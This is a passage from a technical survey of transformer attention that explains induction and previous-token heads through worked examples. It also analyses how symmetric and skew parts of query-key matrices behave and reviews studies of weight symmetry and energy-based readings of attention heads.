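The induction mechanism needs two layers because a token's vector contains no information about the previous token until an attention head adds it. In the model Elhage and colleagues analyzed, only one first-layer head contributed significantly to later keys. It attended mainly to the previous token, and less strongly to the current token and the token two places back.

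*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) turns this description into a test that works on any model. The model is given a random sequence of tokens that repeats. A head counts as an induction head if tokens in the repeat attend to the token that followed their earlier occurrence, and if the head's output raises the probability of the attended token. Because the sequence is random, a model cannot pass the test by relying on memorised common word pairs.

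In models with more than one layer, these heads appeared abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. During the same period, the models became much better at using context. The gap between the loss at the 50th token of a text and the lower loss at the 500th grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. When Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from small models without feed-forward layers, almost all of this gap disappeared. For their largest models, they had only correlational evidence.

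Later work has narrowed the claim that induction heads account for most learning from context. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, removed heads from 12 language models and measured how well the models learned a task from a few examples. Especially in the larger models, this ability depended mainly on function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task as a whole. But many function-vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training.

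The two results are compatible because Olsson and colleagues measured how loss falls along a text, while Yin and Steinhardt measured performance on tasks. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) used both measures on an ordinary model, looped models and models that gain layers during training. In all of them, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did. In the grown and looped models, induction heads eventually mattered more than function-vector heads for predicting tokens late in a text. These models also relied on induction heads more than the ordinary model did.

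The causal evidence that models rely on induction heads for repetitive material remains strong. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter models predicted synthetic sequences no better than chance once their induction heads were switched off. A 3-billion-parameter model became much worse but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect.

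### A previous-token head in numbers

A head needs information about position to attend to the previous token. Elhage and colleagues point out that if positions are coded by sines and cosines, moving one place rotates the code, so a query-key matrix that applies a rotation can make the head attend to the token at any fixed distance.

For a small example, code position i with the angles π/2 and π/4:

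p_i = (cos(πi/2), sin(πi/2), cos(πi/4), sin(πi/4))

Let W rotate the first pair of entries by π/2 and the second pair by π/4. Then W p_j = p_{j+1}, so token i gives token j the score p_i · p_{j+1}, which is largest when j is the position just before i. With d = i − j for the distance, θ for the two angles and sums over both of them, the three matrices give the scores

W: Σ cos(θ(d − 1))

S: Σ cos θ cos(θd)

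T: Σ sin θ sin(θd)

The last two add up to the first by the addition formula for the cosine.

| Attended token | d | Score from W | Score from S | Score from T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next | −1 | −1 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Itself | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Previous | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Two back | 2 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |

With a causal mask, β = 4, and only the last three rows available, W puts 99% of the attention on the previous token. S puts 29% on the previous token, 67% on the current token and 4% on the token two positions back.

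Without a mask the loss is worse, because S gives the previous and the next token the same score. This does not depend on the choice of angles. If the score is any function g(d) of the distance, its symmetric part is

½ [ g(d) + g(−d) ]

which is the same for d and −d. The skew part contains all the information about direction. Reversing its sign turns the previous-token head into a next-token head, which has the same pair energy.

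The preference for the token itself depends on the angles. S gives the token itself a score of Σ cos θ and the previous token a score of Σ cos² θ. For angles strictly between 0 and 90 degrees, cos θ is larger than cos² θ, so S ranks the token itself first. Raising β makes this worse by putting more attention on the token itself.

The skew part accounts for 75% of the sum of squared entries of W in this example. This percentage alone does not predict how much removing the skew part affects attention, because that depends on which scores change. In the next example, the skew part has a smaller share, but no change of β can undo the effect of removing it.

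### An induction head in numbers

Suppose that a previous-token head has already run, so that each token x_j contains its own content c_j and a record r_j of its predecessor's content. Every letter of the alphabet gets its own entry in c and in r, equal to one if the letter is present and zero otherwise. The induction head compares the query's content with the key's record:

x_i^T W x_j = c_i · r_j

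Swapping the two tokens compares the query's record with the key's content instead. The symmetric part averages the two comparisons:

x_i^T S x_j = ½ ( c_i · r_j + r_i · c_j )

We compute the attention of the last A in the sequence C A B C A, with β = 6. An induction head should select B, the token that followed the first A.

| Position | Token | Record | Score from W | Weight | Score from S | Weight |
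|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | none | 0 | 0.00 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| 2 | A | C | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 3 | B | A | 1 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| 4 | C | B | 0 | 0.00 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| 5 | A | C | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.02 |

With W, B receives 99% of the attention. With S, it receives 32%, and so does each of the two Cs. The Cs match because the last A has a record of C, its own predecessor. If the head copies whatever it attends to, it supports C as the next token twice as strongly as B.

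The skew part corrects this error in the full matrix by adding ½ to the score of B and subtracting ½ from the score of each C.

The three scores are tied, so a larger β can bring the weight on B close to one third but never above it. The causal mask does not break the tie, because both Cs come before the query. The same problem occurs whenever the letter before the query differs from the letter to be copied, since the token immediately before the query always matches the query's record. If there is only one correct token, S then gives it at most half of the attention. In a sequence such as A B A, where B is both the query's predecessor and the correct token, this problem does not arise.

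In this example, S and T each account for half of the sum of W's squared entries. The comparison is symmetric, since it depends only on whether two letters are the same, but W is asymmetric because the head reads content on the query side and the record on the key side. A head that matches equal tokens therefore need not have a symmetric W. Olsson and colleagues observe that the attended token's own content is largely irrelevant to an induction head's attention pattern, but S makes that content relevant.

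Replacing W with S in the previous-token head can damage induction even more. Suppose the induction head keeps its full matrix, but the records come from the previous-token head of the last example, run with S and β = 4. Each later token then mostly records itself, so the last A matches the records at the two As. Together the two As get 94% of its attention, and B gets 4%. With the full matrix in both heads, B gets 99%.

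These matrices are idealised, but there is some reason to expect that training can produce similarly simple ones. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found an interpretable structure in the weight matrices that form an induction head. For a minimal task and a modified transformer, they proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the parameter space, and in experiments only three of those dimensions accounted for the head's emergence. The time the head took to emerge grew with the square of the context length. A large model's heads may be less tidy, because they share the token vectors with many other heads and feed-forward layers.

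### Rotary position encoding

The previous-token example stores position in the token vectors, where a single matrix W acts on it. Models with rotary position encoding rotate the queries and keys instead, so that the score becomes

(W_Q x_i)^T R^(j−i) W_K x_j

where R is a rotation by one position. It splits a query or key into pairs of entries and turns each pair at its own speed. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, give the standard range of speeds, from one radian per token down to about one radian per 10,000 tokens.

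The query-key matrix for distance d is therefore

W_d = W_Q^T R^(−d) W_K

If token i attends to token j over a distance d, token j attends to token i over the distance −d. The two scores agree for all possible tokens only if

W_d = W_{−d}^T

for every d. This condition replaces the symmetry of W. Testing whether one of the matrices W_d is symmetric can give the wrong answer in either direction.

If the queries and keys share the same weights, W_Q = W_K, then W_d = W_Q^T R^(−d) W_Q. Its transpose is W_Q^T R^d W_Q, which is W_{−d}, so the head meets the condition. But W_1 is usually not symmetric, so someone who tested only W_1 would find a skew part and wrongly conclude that the scores depend on direction.

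The opposite error can occur in a previous-token head. In the construction by Barbero and colleagues, all tokens have the same key, and every query is that key rotated back by one position. To produce identical keys, the head reads only a component u shared by all tokens. Every W_d is then a multiple of u u^T and therefore symmetric, but the head still attends almost entirely to the previous token. With the angles from the worked example in place of the standard rotary speeds, the multiple is 2 for the previous token and −1 for the next one.

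Barbero and colleagues found heads very similar to this construction in Gemma 7B, an open language model from Google. Of the 16 heads in its first layer, one attends to the previous token and another to the current token, and both rely mostly on the fastest rotations. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia and Salas, 2025) confirms the link between behaviour and rotation speed more generally in language models with rotary encoding. In tasks that depended only on position or only on token identity, Urrutia and Salas could control a transformer's performance by limiting which speeds its heads could use.

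The fastest standard rotation is one radian (57 degrees) per token, which is below 90 degrees. If we make such a head reciprocal by averaging W_d with W_{−d}^T, the earlier argument applies, and every token's score with itself is higher than its score with its predecessor.

O'Desky includes two models with rotary encoding in his survey, Pythia-70M and a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, but examines only W_0, the matrix for distance zero. For a purely positional head of the kind just described, W_0 is symmetric, so this measurement would miss the head's direction completely. It should work better for induction heads that match content with slow rotations, because W_d then barely changes over short distances. Some heads, however, use both position and content. Barbero and colleagues describe one in Gemma that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the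 marker at the start of the text.

Other position encodings use the same query-key matrix at every distance. ALiBi, for example, encodes position without W, by subtracting a fixed penalty from the score for each token of distance. The penalty is the same in both directions, so it does not make the scores asymmetric.

### Query and key biases

Many implementations also add constant vectors to the queries and keys, q_i = W_Q x_i + b_Q and k_j = W_K x_j + b_K. The score then has four terms:

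q_i · k_j = x_i^T W x_j + x_i^T W_Q^T b_K + b_Q^T W_K x_j + b_Q^T b_K

W appears only in the first term. The second and fourth terms are the same for every key that a given query sees, so the softmax cancels them. The third term varies by key and makes some tokens attract attention from every query, which a head can use to direct attention to the start of a text.

Elhage and colleagues note that biases can be absorbed into the weights by adding a constant entry of 1 to each token vector. The extended query-key matrix is symmetric only if W is symmetric and W_Q^T b_K = W_K^T b_Q, so a head with a symmetric W can still give a pair of tokens different scores in the two directions.

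This kind of asymmetry is less serious than a skew part of W. Let a = W_K^T b_Q, so that the third term is a · x_j. Adding a · x_i to all the scores of query i does not change any attention weight. The sum a · x_i + a · x_j is the same in both directions, so if W is symmetric, the new scores are reciprocal. The energy argument then holds if each attended token contributes W x_j + a instead of W x_j, which requires a value bias tied to the query bias.

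A skew part of W cannot disappear in this way if the tokens can vary freely. Only score changes that depend on the query alone leave the softmax output unchanged, and x_i^T T x_j depends on both tokens. A test of a trained head must therefore remove the differences that the softmax would cancel before checking whether the scores are equal in both directions.

### Direction from the causal mask

In a model with a causal mask, a head doesn't need an asymmetric W to attend backwards, because the mask excludes all later tokens. S gives the previous and next tokens equal scores, but the head can attend only to the previous one. In the worked example, the only remaining competitor for attention was the current token itself.

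*Reformer* (Kitaev, Kaiser and Levskaya, 2020) keeps most tokens from attending to themselves, for a different reason. The model saves memory by comparing only tokens whose queries and keys are likely to be similar, so it uses the same weights for both. This makes W symmetric, and a token's score with itself is nearly always higher than its scores with other tokens. The model therefore lets a token attend to itself only when it has no other valid target, as with the first token in a sequence. Kitaev and colleagues report that sharing the weights did not affect performance.

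In the previous-token example with S and β = 4, this rule raises the weight on the previous token from 29% to 88% when the only other available token is the one two back. Setting W to the identity, which is also symmetric, works even better. The scores for distances 0, 1 and 2 are then 2, 0.71 and −1. Because the scores fall with distance and a token cannot attend to itself, the previous token gets 99.9% of the attention. Without the mask, the previous and next tokens would share the attention equally.

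Any score that is highest at the shortest distance will select the previous token if the head has a causal mask and tokens cannot attend to themselves. The small example works only in short texts because its position code repeats every eight tokens. Adding angles that change more slowly with position would make the code work in longer texts.

The Reformer also scales every key to unit length, so the score of token i attending to token j is the length of q_i times the cosine of the angle between q_i and q_j. The score in the other direction uses the length of q_j instead, so the two scores can differ even when W is symmetric. In the example, all position codes have the same length, and the scaling only changes the effective β.

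S can sometimes select the previous token even when tokens are allowed to attend to themselves. If every position has its own entry in the token vector, and W gives a score of one to the previous token and zero to all others, then S gives ½ to both neighbours and zero to the token itself. A causal mask removes the next token, so the previous token has the highest score, and doubling β restores the original attention weights exactly. The loss in the first example came from the slow angles of its position code, which give neighbouring positions similar codes.

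#### Where the mask gets its information

A mask alone does not distinguish the nearest earlier token from the others. Barbero and colleagues use sequences with repeated tokens to prove that a head without position encoding cannot be a previous-token head. If the first three tokens have identical vectors, the third gives all three the same score, whatever W is, so each gets a third of its attention.

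This proof assumes that repeated tokens enter the head with the same vectors, which may not be true in later layers. With a causal mask, each token attends to a different set of predecessors, so earlier layers can leave traces of position in the token vectors. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) attributes these traces to nearby tokens having similar embeddings. If similarity falls with distance, a symmetric W can select the previous token under the Reformer's rule.

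A model can also build distance into the scores directly. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows that a distance penalty, combined with a causal mask, makes attention fall off exponentially within a layer. If W is zero and tokens cannot attend to themselves, this penalty alone produces a previous-token head. The paper also shows that early tokens still gain influence over several layers, because information can pass through intermediate tokens. One layer's attention pattern therefore does not show how far information travels in the whole model.

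#### Induction with a symmetric matrix

In the C A B C A example, the mask could not remove S's false matches because they were earlier tokens. An induction head can still work with a symmetric W if something else provides the shift by one token.

Olsson and colleagues tested an architecture that provides it. Each head mixes the key of a token with the key of the preceding one, in a learned proportion. If the head uses only the preceding key, the score of token i attending to token j is x_i^T W x_{j−1}. The head then only has to compare the content of two tokens, so W can be the identity. In C A B C A, this again gives B 99% of the attention at β = 6, without a separate previous-token head. In the experiments, one-layer models with mixed keys learned to use context, while ordinary one-layer models hardly did.

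GPT-2 appears to have a second way of building induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues call pointer arithmetic. A first head attends from a token to its earlier copies and records their position. The induction head then moves this position forward by one and attends to the token there. Here the query contains the recorded position, and the key contains the position of its own token.

Here the symmetric part S can still pick out the correct position. Let p(i) be the recorded position of an earlier copy of token i, and assume that tokens without an earlier copy record nothing. If every position again has its own entry, W gives a score of one when j = p(i) + 1. S also adds the reverse match, i = p(j) + 1. Since p(j) < j, the reverse match requires i ≤ j, but the mask allows only j ≤ i. The reverse match can therefore occur only when j = i, where the original match also occurs, so S creates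 no false matches among the earlier tokens.

For the last A in C A B C A, using only the symmetric part S lowers the weight on B from 99% to 83% at β = 6, and doubling β brings it back to 99%. With the other mechanism, the weight fell to 32% and could not recover. Before the change, the two heads attend in the same way and have the same function, so their attention patterns do not show which one depends on its skew part. Models with only rotary encoding also cannot use pointer arithmetic, because their token vectors contain no position code for a head to copy.

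In a model with a causal mask, directed attention is therefore not evidence of an asymmetric W. Finding out whether a particular head needs its skew part requires examining its weights, or removing the skew part and measuring the effect.

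## How asymmetric trained heads are, and what happens when the asymmetry is removed

Trained heads tend to be more symmetric than random ones, but a typical head in a language model still seems to have almost as much weight in its skew part as in its symmetric part. Experiments that weakened or strengthened one of the two parts in working models suggest that both matter, but they did not replace W with its symmetric part S in a head with a known task.

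### The symmetric share

Write |W|² for the sum of the squared entries of W. It equals |S|² + |T|², so the symmetric share |S|²/|W|² lies between zero and one. Inserting S = (W + W^T)/2 gives

|S|²/|W|² = 1/2 + tr(W²) / (2|W|²)

The trace of W² is the sum of the products W_ab W_ba, each of which multiplies an entry by its mirror image across the diagonal. The share is one if mirror entries are equal, zero if they are negatives of each other, and close to one half if they are unrelated, because the products then mostly cancel. For the running example with rows (2, 3) and (−1, 1), the trace is 4 + 1 − 3 − 3 = −1, so the share is 1/2 − 1/30, or 7/15.

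Computing the share doesn't require building W, because tr(W²) equals tr((W_K W_Q^T)²). The smaller matrix W_K W_Q^T contains the dot products between the directions the head reads keys from and the directions it reads queries from. If every key direction is orthogonal to every query direction, the trace is zero and the share is exactly one half.

Random heads also have a share of about one half. O'Desky proves that if W_Q and W_K have independent Gaussian entries, the expected share is 1/2 + 1/(2N) for any head width, where N is the length of the token vectors. Flipping the sign of one column of W_Q flips the sign of one row of W without changing any probabilities, so the product of two different entries that mirror each other across the diagonal averages zero. The extra 1/(2N) comes only from the N diagonal entries, which are their own mirror images. For GPT-2 small, with N = 768, the baseline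 is 0.5007, and a random head is typically within about 0.001 of it.

### Fourteen language models

O'Desky compared this baseline with 9,512 trained heads from fourteen models that generate text from left to right, mostly in the GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM families. In each model, between 76% and 99% of the heads were above the baseline, whereas roughly half would be by chance. Some heads were almost entirely symmetric.

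These percentages do not show how far above the baseline the heads are, but O'Desky's pairing score gives a rough idea. It compares the positive eigenvalues of S with the absolute values of the negative ones, and equals one when the two lists match. The median score in each model is between 0.77 and 0.87. O'Desky also found that in thirteen of the models, the relative sizes of T and of the two lists tend to be close to values that a rank-one matrix could have. If they matched such values exactly, the median pairing scores would correspond to symmetric shares between 0.50 and 0.51.

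This is only an estimate, because the match is approximate and the heads are far from rank one. It still suggests that the typical excess is small and that a minority of heads are much more symmetric than the rest.

### Encoders and decoders

Saponati and colleagues compared how the training task shapes W in encoders, which see a whole text and learn to fill in missing tokens, and in decoders, which learn to predict the next token. When a model uses token j to predict token i, training in effect adds a multiple of x_i x_j^T to W. A decoder only predicts later tokens from earlier ones. An encoder uses the same pair in both directions, which also adds a multiple of the transpose, x_j x_i^T. If the two multiples are similar, the combined change is nearly symmetric.

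For decoders, they prove under their assumptions that the changes to W produce more large-norm columns than large-norm rows. Each column of W corresponds to one entry of the attended token's vector, so a column with a large norm gives that entry a strong effect on the scores.

They test these predictions with two scores. The symmetry score is

s = 2 (|S|² − |T|²) / |W|²

which is four times the symmetric share minus two. It therefore measures the same thing as O'Desky's share on a different scale. The directionality score compares unusually long rows with unusually long columns:

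d = (r − c) / (r + c)

Here r is the total length of all rows whose length exceeds the average by a set number of standard deviations, and c is the same total for columns. A negative score means large columns dominate. The table shows the measures for four kinds of large matrix.

| Matrix | Symmetric share | Symmetry score | Directionality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Skew | 0 | −2 | 0 |
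| Random | just above ½ | about 0 | about 0 |
| One column of ones, zeros elsewhere | just above ½ | about 0 | −1 |

The directionality score is zero for a skew matrix, as it is for a symmetric one, because each row has the same norm as the matching column. The score therefore doesn't measure the skew part. A large negative score also doesn't mean that tokens tend to attend backwards.

Saponati and colleagues computed the scores for many trained models, including the encoders BERT and ModernBERT and decoders from the GPT, Llama 3, Phi and Mistral families. Encoders were consistently more symmetric, and decoders were more directional. Vision and audio models showed the same difference. They also trained 12-layer models from scratch on three text collections. Both scores started at zero, and during training the encoders became more symmetric than the decoders. In the encoders, late layers ended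 up more symmetric than early ones and converged faster.

#### Whether the two surveys conflict

The two surveys use different comparisons and do not conflict, since decoders can be less symmetric than encoders and still more symmetric than chance. O'Desky says his count corroborates the earlier results, but notes that the theorem in that earlier work explains the bias towards symmetry only for bidirectional training, which leaves the bias in decoders unexplained.

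The two papers together suggest one possible reason. A single change x_i x_j^T has a symmetric share of

½ + ½ cos² φ

where φ is the angle between the two tokens. This is never below one half, whether the change is positive or negative, and tokens in a trained model are rarely exactly orthogonal. But W is the sum of a great many changes, and their cross terms could push the share either way, so this falls short of an explanation.

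A more serious difference is that O'Desky measures single heads, while Saponati and colleagues compute one matrix for each layer. Multiplying a layer's full query and key weights gives the sum of its heads' matrices, in which skew parts can cancel. Suppose an encoder layer has a previous-token head with matrix W and a next-token head with matrix W^T. Their sum is 2S, which is symmetric even though both heads depend on their skew parts. The symmetry of encoder layers is therefore weak evidence about individual encoder heads, and O'Desky's survey does not include encoders.

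### What the share misses

The share does not distinguish a precise mechanism from noise. The idealised induction head of the previous section has tr(W²) = 0, so its share is exactly one half, almost the same as for a random matrix.

A high symmetric share can also be misleading. If a previous-token head works by rotating a position code through an angle θ, its symmetric share is cos² θ. At 10 degrees this is 97%, but only the remaining 3% distinguishes earlier tokens from later ones.

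For a head that reads queries and keys from orthogonal directions, we can work out in general what replacing W by S would do. Write W as a sum of terms σ_k u_k v_k^T, where u_k is a query direction, v_k is a key direction and σ_k is the strength of the match. Then

x^T S y = ½ Σ_k σ_k [ (u_k · x)(v_k · y) + (v_k · x)(u_k · y) ]

Removing the asymmetry halves the strength of every match and adds a reverse match at that same half strength. The false matches in the induction example were reverse matches of this kind. The nonzero eigenvalues of S are then ±σ_k/2, and the nonzero singular values of T are σ_k/2, each appearing twice, so S and T are equally strong for every k.

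Trained heads come close to this pattern. Within each head, O'Desky sorted the sizes of the eigenvalues of S and the singular values of T, and the median correlation between the two lists was at least 0.986 in every model. Random heads with long token vectors would show a similar match, so the correlation is not a sign of learned structure. Still, it means that T is usually much more than a small correction to S.

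#### Weights and tokens

Measures based on weights alone also don't account for where the tokens lie. Let C be the average of x x^T over the tokens that a head receives. The mean squared score of two independently drawn tokens is |C^½ W C^½|², so the skew share of C^½ W C^½ is more relevant than that of W. The two shares can be very different. In an earlier example, 86% of the squared weight was skew, but the skew part contributed nothing to any score between the actual tokens.

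Cho, Han and Jin (2026), in *Balancing Fidelity and Diversity in Diffusion Models via Symmetric Attention Decomposition*, measured the scores of actual tokens in Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), which generates an image from a text prompt by removing noise step by step. Their index, the symmetric share of the squared scores minus the skew share, was about 0.66. The symmetric share was therefore about 83%, much higher than the estimate for language-model weights.

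Besides the difference in models, the gap could partly come from a constant in the scores that has no effect on attention. If all tokens share a component m, every score includes the same number, m^T W m, which is measured as symmetric but cancels in the softmax. Subtracting each query's average score before comparing the two directions would give a fairer measurement.

### Equal numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues

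O'Desky's signature theorem explains why S has as many negative as positive eigenvalues in every head he examined. The signature of a symmetric matrix is its count of positive, negative and zero eigenvalues. Since T does not contribute to a token's score with itself,

x^T S x = q · k = ¼ |q + k|² − ¼ |q − k|²

where q = W_Q x and k = W_K x are the query and key of the same token. For a head of width n, each squared length is a sum of n squares, so the right-hand side has n squares with a plus sign and n with a minus sign. If the n rows of W_Q and the n rows of W_K are all linearly independent, so are these 2n squares. By a classical result called Sylvester's law of inertia, S then has exactly n positive and n negative eigenvalues, and the rest are zero.

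The rows can be independent only if 2n is at most N, and then they are independent for almost all weights. The theorem fails when queries and keys share weights, because then q = k, the second term vanishes and S has no negative eigenvalues.

The equal counts come from the design of the head, so they are not evidence about language, but they affect whether an energy has a minimum. Suppose a single token x has the energy −½ x^T S x. As x grows, the energy falls without limit in directions where q = k and rises without limit in directions where q = −k. The origin is therefore a saddle, and the energy has no minimum. Reversing the energy's sign swaps the two kinds of direction, so there is still no minimum. A minimum does exist if the tokens are confined, for example by a normalisation step that keeps them on a sphere. The lowest point on the sphere lies along the eigenvector of S with the largest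 eigenvalue.

Training does affect the sizes of the eigenvalues. O'Desky counts a head as balanced if the squared differences between its sorted positive and negative eigenvalues add up to at most 2% of |S|². The positive side is stronger in 57.4% of heads, the negative side is stronger in 14.1%, and the remaining 28.5% are balanced. These proportions vary by model family. The positive side is stronger in 79% of the heads in OPT-125M but in only 23% of those in BLOOM-7B1, where most are balanced. For symmetric attention, the sizes help determine where tokens settle, so equal counts of positive and negative eigenvalues do not mean that all heads would behave alike.

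### Removing components of S or T

*Spectral Query-Key Product Weight Steering for Training-Free VLM Hallucination Mitigation* edits models that describe images, to reduce how often they mention objects that are not in the picture. The edit removes the strongest components of each head's query-key matrix in the middle third of the layers. One variant removes components only from S, and another only from T.

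The "symmetric-only" variant weakens S and leaves T in place, which is nearly the opposite of replacing W with S. The skew variant is closer to that replacement, but it removes only a few components of T.

The table gives a per-sentence score for mentions of absent objects (lower is better). The edits removed three components of W or S in Qwen and Pixtral, and one in InternVL. They removed twice as many from T because the singular values of a skew matrix come in equal pairs.

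| Components removed | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B | Pixtral-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4 | 33.8 | 34.1 |
| Strongest of W | 28.6 | 33.2 | 33.8 |
| Strongest of S | 29.5 | 33.4 | 34.1 |
| Strongest of T | 31.6 | 34.0 | 35.1 |
| Random ones of W | 31.3 | 34.0 | 34.0 |

The paper concludes that the tendency to invent objects lies mainly in the symmetric part, but the evidence is clear only in Qwen. On 1,000 images, removing components of S lowered Qwen's score by 2.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 3.0. When components of T were removed instead, the interval included zero. In Pixtral, neither edit had a clear effect on this score. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for T in Pixtral, with a rise of almost one point in the main results and a fall of 0.1 in the table of confidence intervals.

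Removing components of T did lower Qwen's score on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about objects in images, from 86.2 to 82.9. Its score on MMMU, a test of knowledge and reasoning with images, fell from 51.6 to 49.4. Removing components of S instead gave scores of 86.5 on POPE and 50.9 on MMMU. The paper says that removing components of T made the probe and capability results worse in all three models, but InternVL's scores on POPE and MMMU rose slightly. Without confidence intervals for these tests, the small changes are hard to interpret.

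The variants also do not fully separate S from T. In these models several query heads share one set of keys, so the edit changes only the query weights. Let D be the intended change to W, and let P be the projection onto the directions from which the head reads its keys. The actual change is approximately DP. Even if D is symmetric, DP generally has a skew part, so the symmetric-only edit also changes T. The paper describes these edits as the closest that query weights alone can achieve. The paper also leaves out the models' rotary position encoding.

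### Strengthening or weakening T in image generators

Cho and colleagues changed T as a whole by replacing S + T with S + αT in the self-attention layers of SDXL. They computed the resulting change in the attention output before the value matrix is applied, then multiplied that change by a second number, β. For small changes, this has about the same effect as multiplying T by 1 + β(α − 1). They tested the method on 1,000 captions from the COCO image collection. ImageReward estimates how much people would like an image as a response to its prompt, while the aesthetic score rates only the image's appearance.

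| α | β | Approximate scale of T | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1 | 0.546 | 5.64 |
| 1.05 | 5 | 1.25 | 0.576 | 5.67 |
| 1.10 | 5 | 1.5 | 0.442 | 5.72 |
| 1.15 | 4 | 1.6 | 0.338 | 5.73 |

A slightly stronger T thus gave slightly better results, while larger increases made the images more attractive but less suited to their prompts. In another test on 350 captions, setting α = 1.20 and β = 5, which roughly doubles T, lowered ImageReward from 0.49 to −1.49.

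Cho and colleagues think of S as an energy landscape and of T as a circulation that moves the model out of incoherent mixtures. In support, they report that the perturbation raised the average ImageReward of the lowest-scoring fifth of images from −1.29 to −0.82 and lowered that of the highest-scoring fifth from 1.81 to 1.72.

Regression to the mean would produce the same pattern. The worst images are partly the result of bad luck, so almost any change to the generation process should, on average, improve them and make the best images worse. The results for Stable Diffusion 3, a newer model, also fit this explanation. In that model, the method weakened T to about 0.85 of its strength for α = 0.95 and β = 3. The average for the whole set barely changed, from 0.862 to 0.870, but the worst fifth improved by 0.45, about as much as it did in SDXL when T was strengthened. A matched random perturbation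 would show how much of the improvement depends on T, but the published tables do not include one.

The energy is only weakly related to image quality. Cho and colleagues define it as a quadratic function of the features that attention retrieves, using only the symmetric part of the scores. Over 10,000 images, lower energy was associated with higher aesthetic scores (rank correlation 0.27) and lower diversity (−0.28). By the signature theorem, such a quadratic function generally has no minimum, so a low value does not mean the features are close to a stable state.

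The same paper shows images generated with S alone and with T alone. According to Cho and colleagues, S preserves the overall structure of objects, while T produces fine, irregular details. Using S alone is the same as replacing W with S, but they give no scores for these images. It is also unknown what the individual heads do, and image patches have no order comparable to word order in text.

### Starting or training with symmetric weights

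Researchers can also make W symmetric before training instead of altering a trained model. Saponati and colleagues did this with encoders, then let training change the weights freely. They report in their summary of the work that the symmetric start reduced training time by up to 70% without hurting accuracy. That is the largest saving, so the typical one may be much smaller.

The result fits the paper's theory, since the model starts with a structure it would otherwise have to learn through bidirectional training. Training can add a skew part back, so the result does not show that encoders can do without T. For decoders, the theory gives no reason to expect the same benefit.

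The Reformer shares the query and key weights, which keeps W symmetric throughout training. The Reformer paper reports no loss of performance, so a model trained under this constraint can find other ways to do what T would do. We can infer little from this about what happens when T is removed from a trained head that relies on it.

Sharing the query and key weights is a stronger restriction than symmetry, so a model that performs badly with shared weights might still do well with a symmetric W that has eigenvalues of both signs.

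### A direct test on known heads

None of these experiments replaces W by S in a trained previous-token or induction head and then measures the loss or the accuracy of copying. Such a test would be fairly simple, because the score from S is the average of the two directions:

x_i^T S x_j = ½ ( q_i · k_j + q_j · k_i )

A program can remove the asymmetry by averaging a head's full table of scores with its transpose before applying the causal mask. This needs no new weights, so S can have a higher rank than an ordinary head allows. With rotary encoding, the same averaging automatically combines the matrix for distance d with the transpose of the matrix for distance −d. Query and key biases should stay outside the average, because averaging would turn a term that depends only on the query, which the softmax cancels, into one that depends on the key.

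The induction heads can be found with repeated random sequences, and the previous-token heads from their attention on ordinary text. The experiment would replace the scores in one group of heads, then in the other, then in both. It should replace them in all the heads of a group at once, because if only one head were changed, the others might compensate. The most important measurements are the attention on the correct token, the accuracy on the second half of a repeated sequence, and the loss on ordinary text.

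Several controls would help to interpret the result:

- removing the whole head, which shows how much of its contribution survives with S
- subtracting a random component that changes the scores as much as removing T does
- replacing W by S in other heads of the same layers
- refitting β after the replacement, since S often keeps the right order of scores but makes the differences smaller

The last control could also distinguish the two kinds of induction head, since in the idealised examples a larger β rescued only the head that uses pointer arithmetic.

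The experiment could also reduce T gradually by replacing W with S + αT and lowering α from 1 to 0. A sharp drop in copying accuracy near a particular α would show how much of T the head needs. If accuracy fell at first but recovered after brief further training with W kept symmetric, the model would have found a substitute for T.

Even if the heads kept working with S, the model would not necessarily have a joint energy, because it would still have untied value matrices, separate softmaxes and a causal mask.

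## Energy functions read from single heads of GPT-2

Some physicists have read an energy function from the query-key matrix of an attention head without first making the matrix symmetric. In *Capturing AI's Attention*, Huo and Johnson (2025) treat each token vector as a spin, a model of a tiny magnet, and the attention score as the interaction between two spins. In *Testing the spin-bath view of self-attention*, Bhattacharjee and Lee (2025) applied this picture to all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 language model. They present their results as the first strong evidence for the picture in a real model.

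### One pair, two energies

If x_i is the query token and x_j the key token, Huo and Johnson's energy is

H(x_i, x_j) = −x_i^T W x_j

This is the attention score with a minus sign. Exchanging the two tokens changes it:

H(x_i, x_j) − H(x_j, x_i) = −2 x_i^T T x_j

In the running example, the two energies are −3 and +1. Bhattacharjee and Lee compare H to the Heisenberg model of magnetism, where two spins S_1 and S_2 have the energy −J S_1 · S_2, which stays the same when the spins are swapped.

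In some magnets, the matrix that couples two spins has a skew part, which physicists call the Dzyaloshinskii–Moriya interaction. The pair still has a single energy, because the matrix is transposed when the two spins swap roles. An attention head uses the same W in both directions, so its two energies are equal for every pair of tokens only if W is symmetric.

GPT-2's causal mask lets only the later token of a pair attend to the earlier one, so each pair has one energy. We could add these energies into a single function of all the tokens for any query-key matrix W. But masked attention wouldn't follow that function's gradient, because it lacks the reaction term that would update the earlier token in response to the later one.

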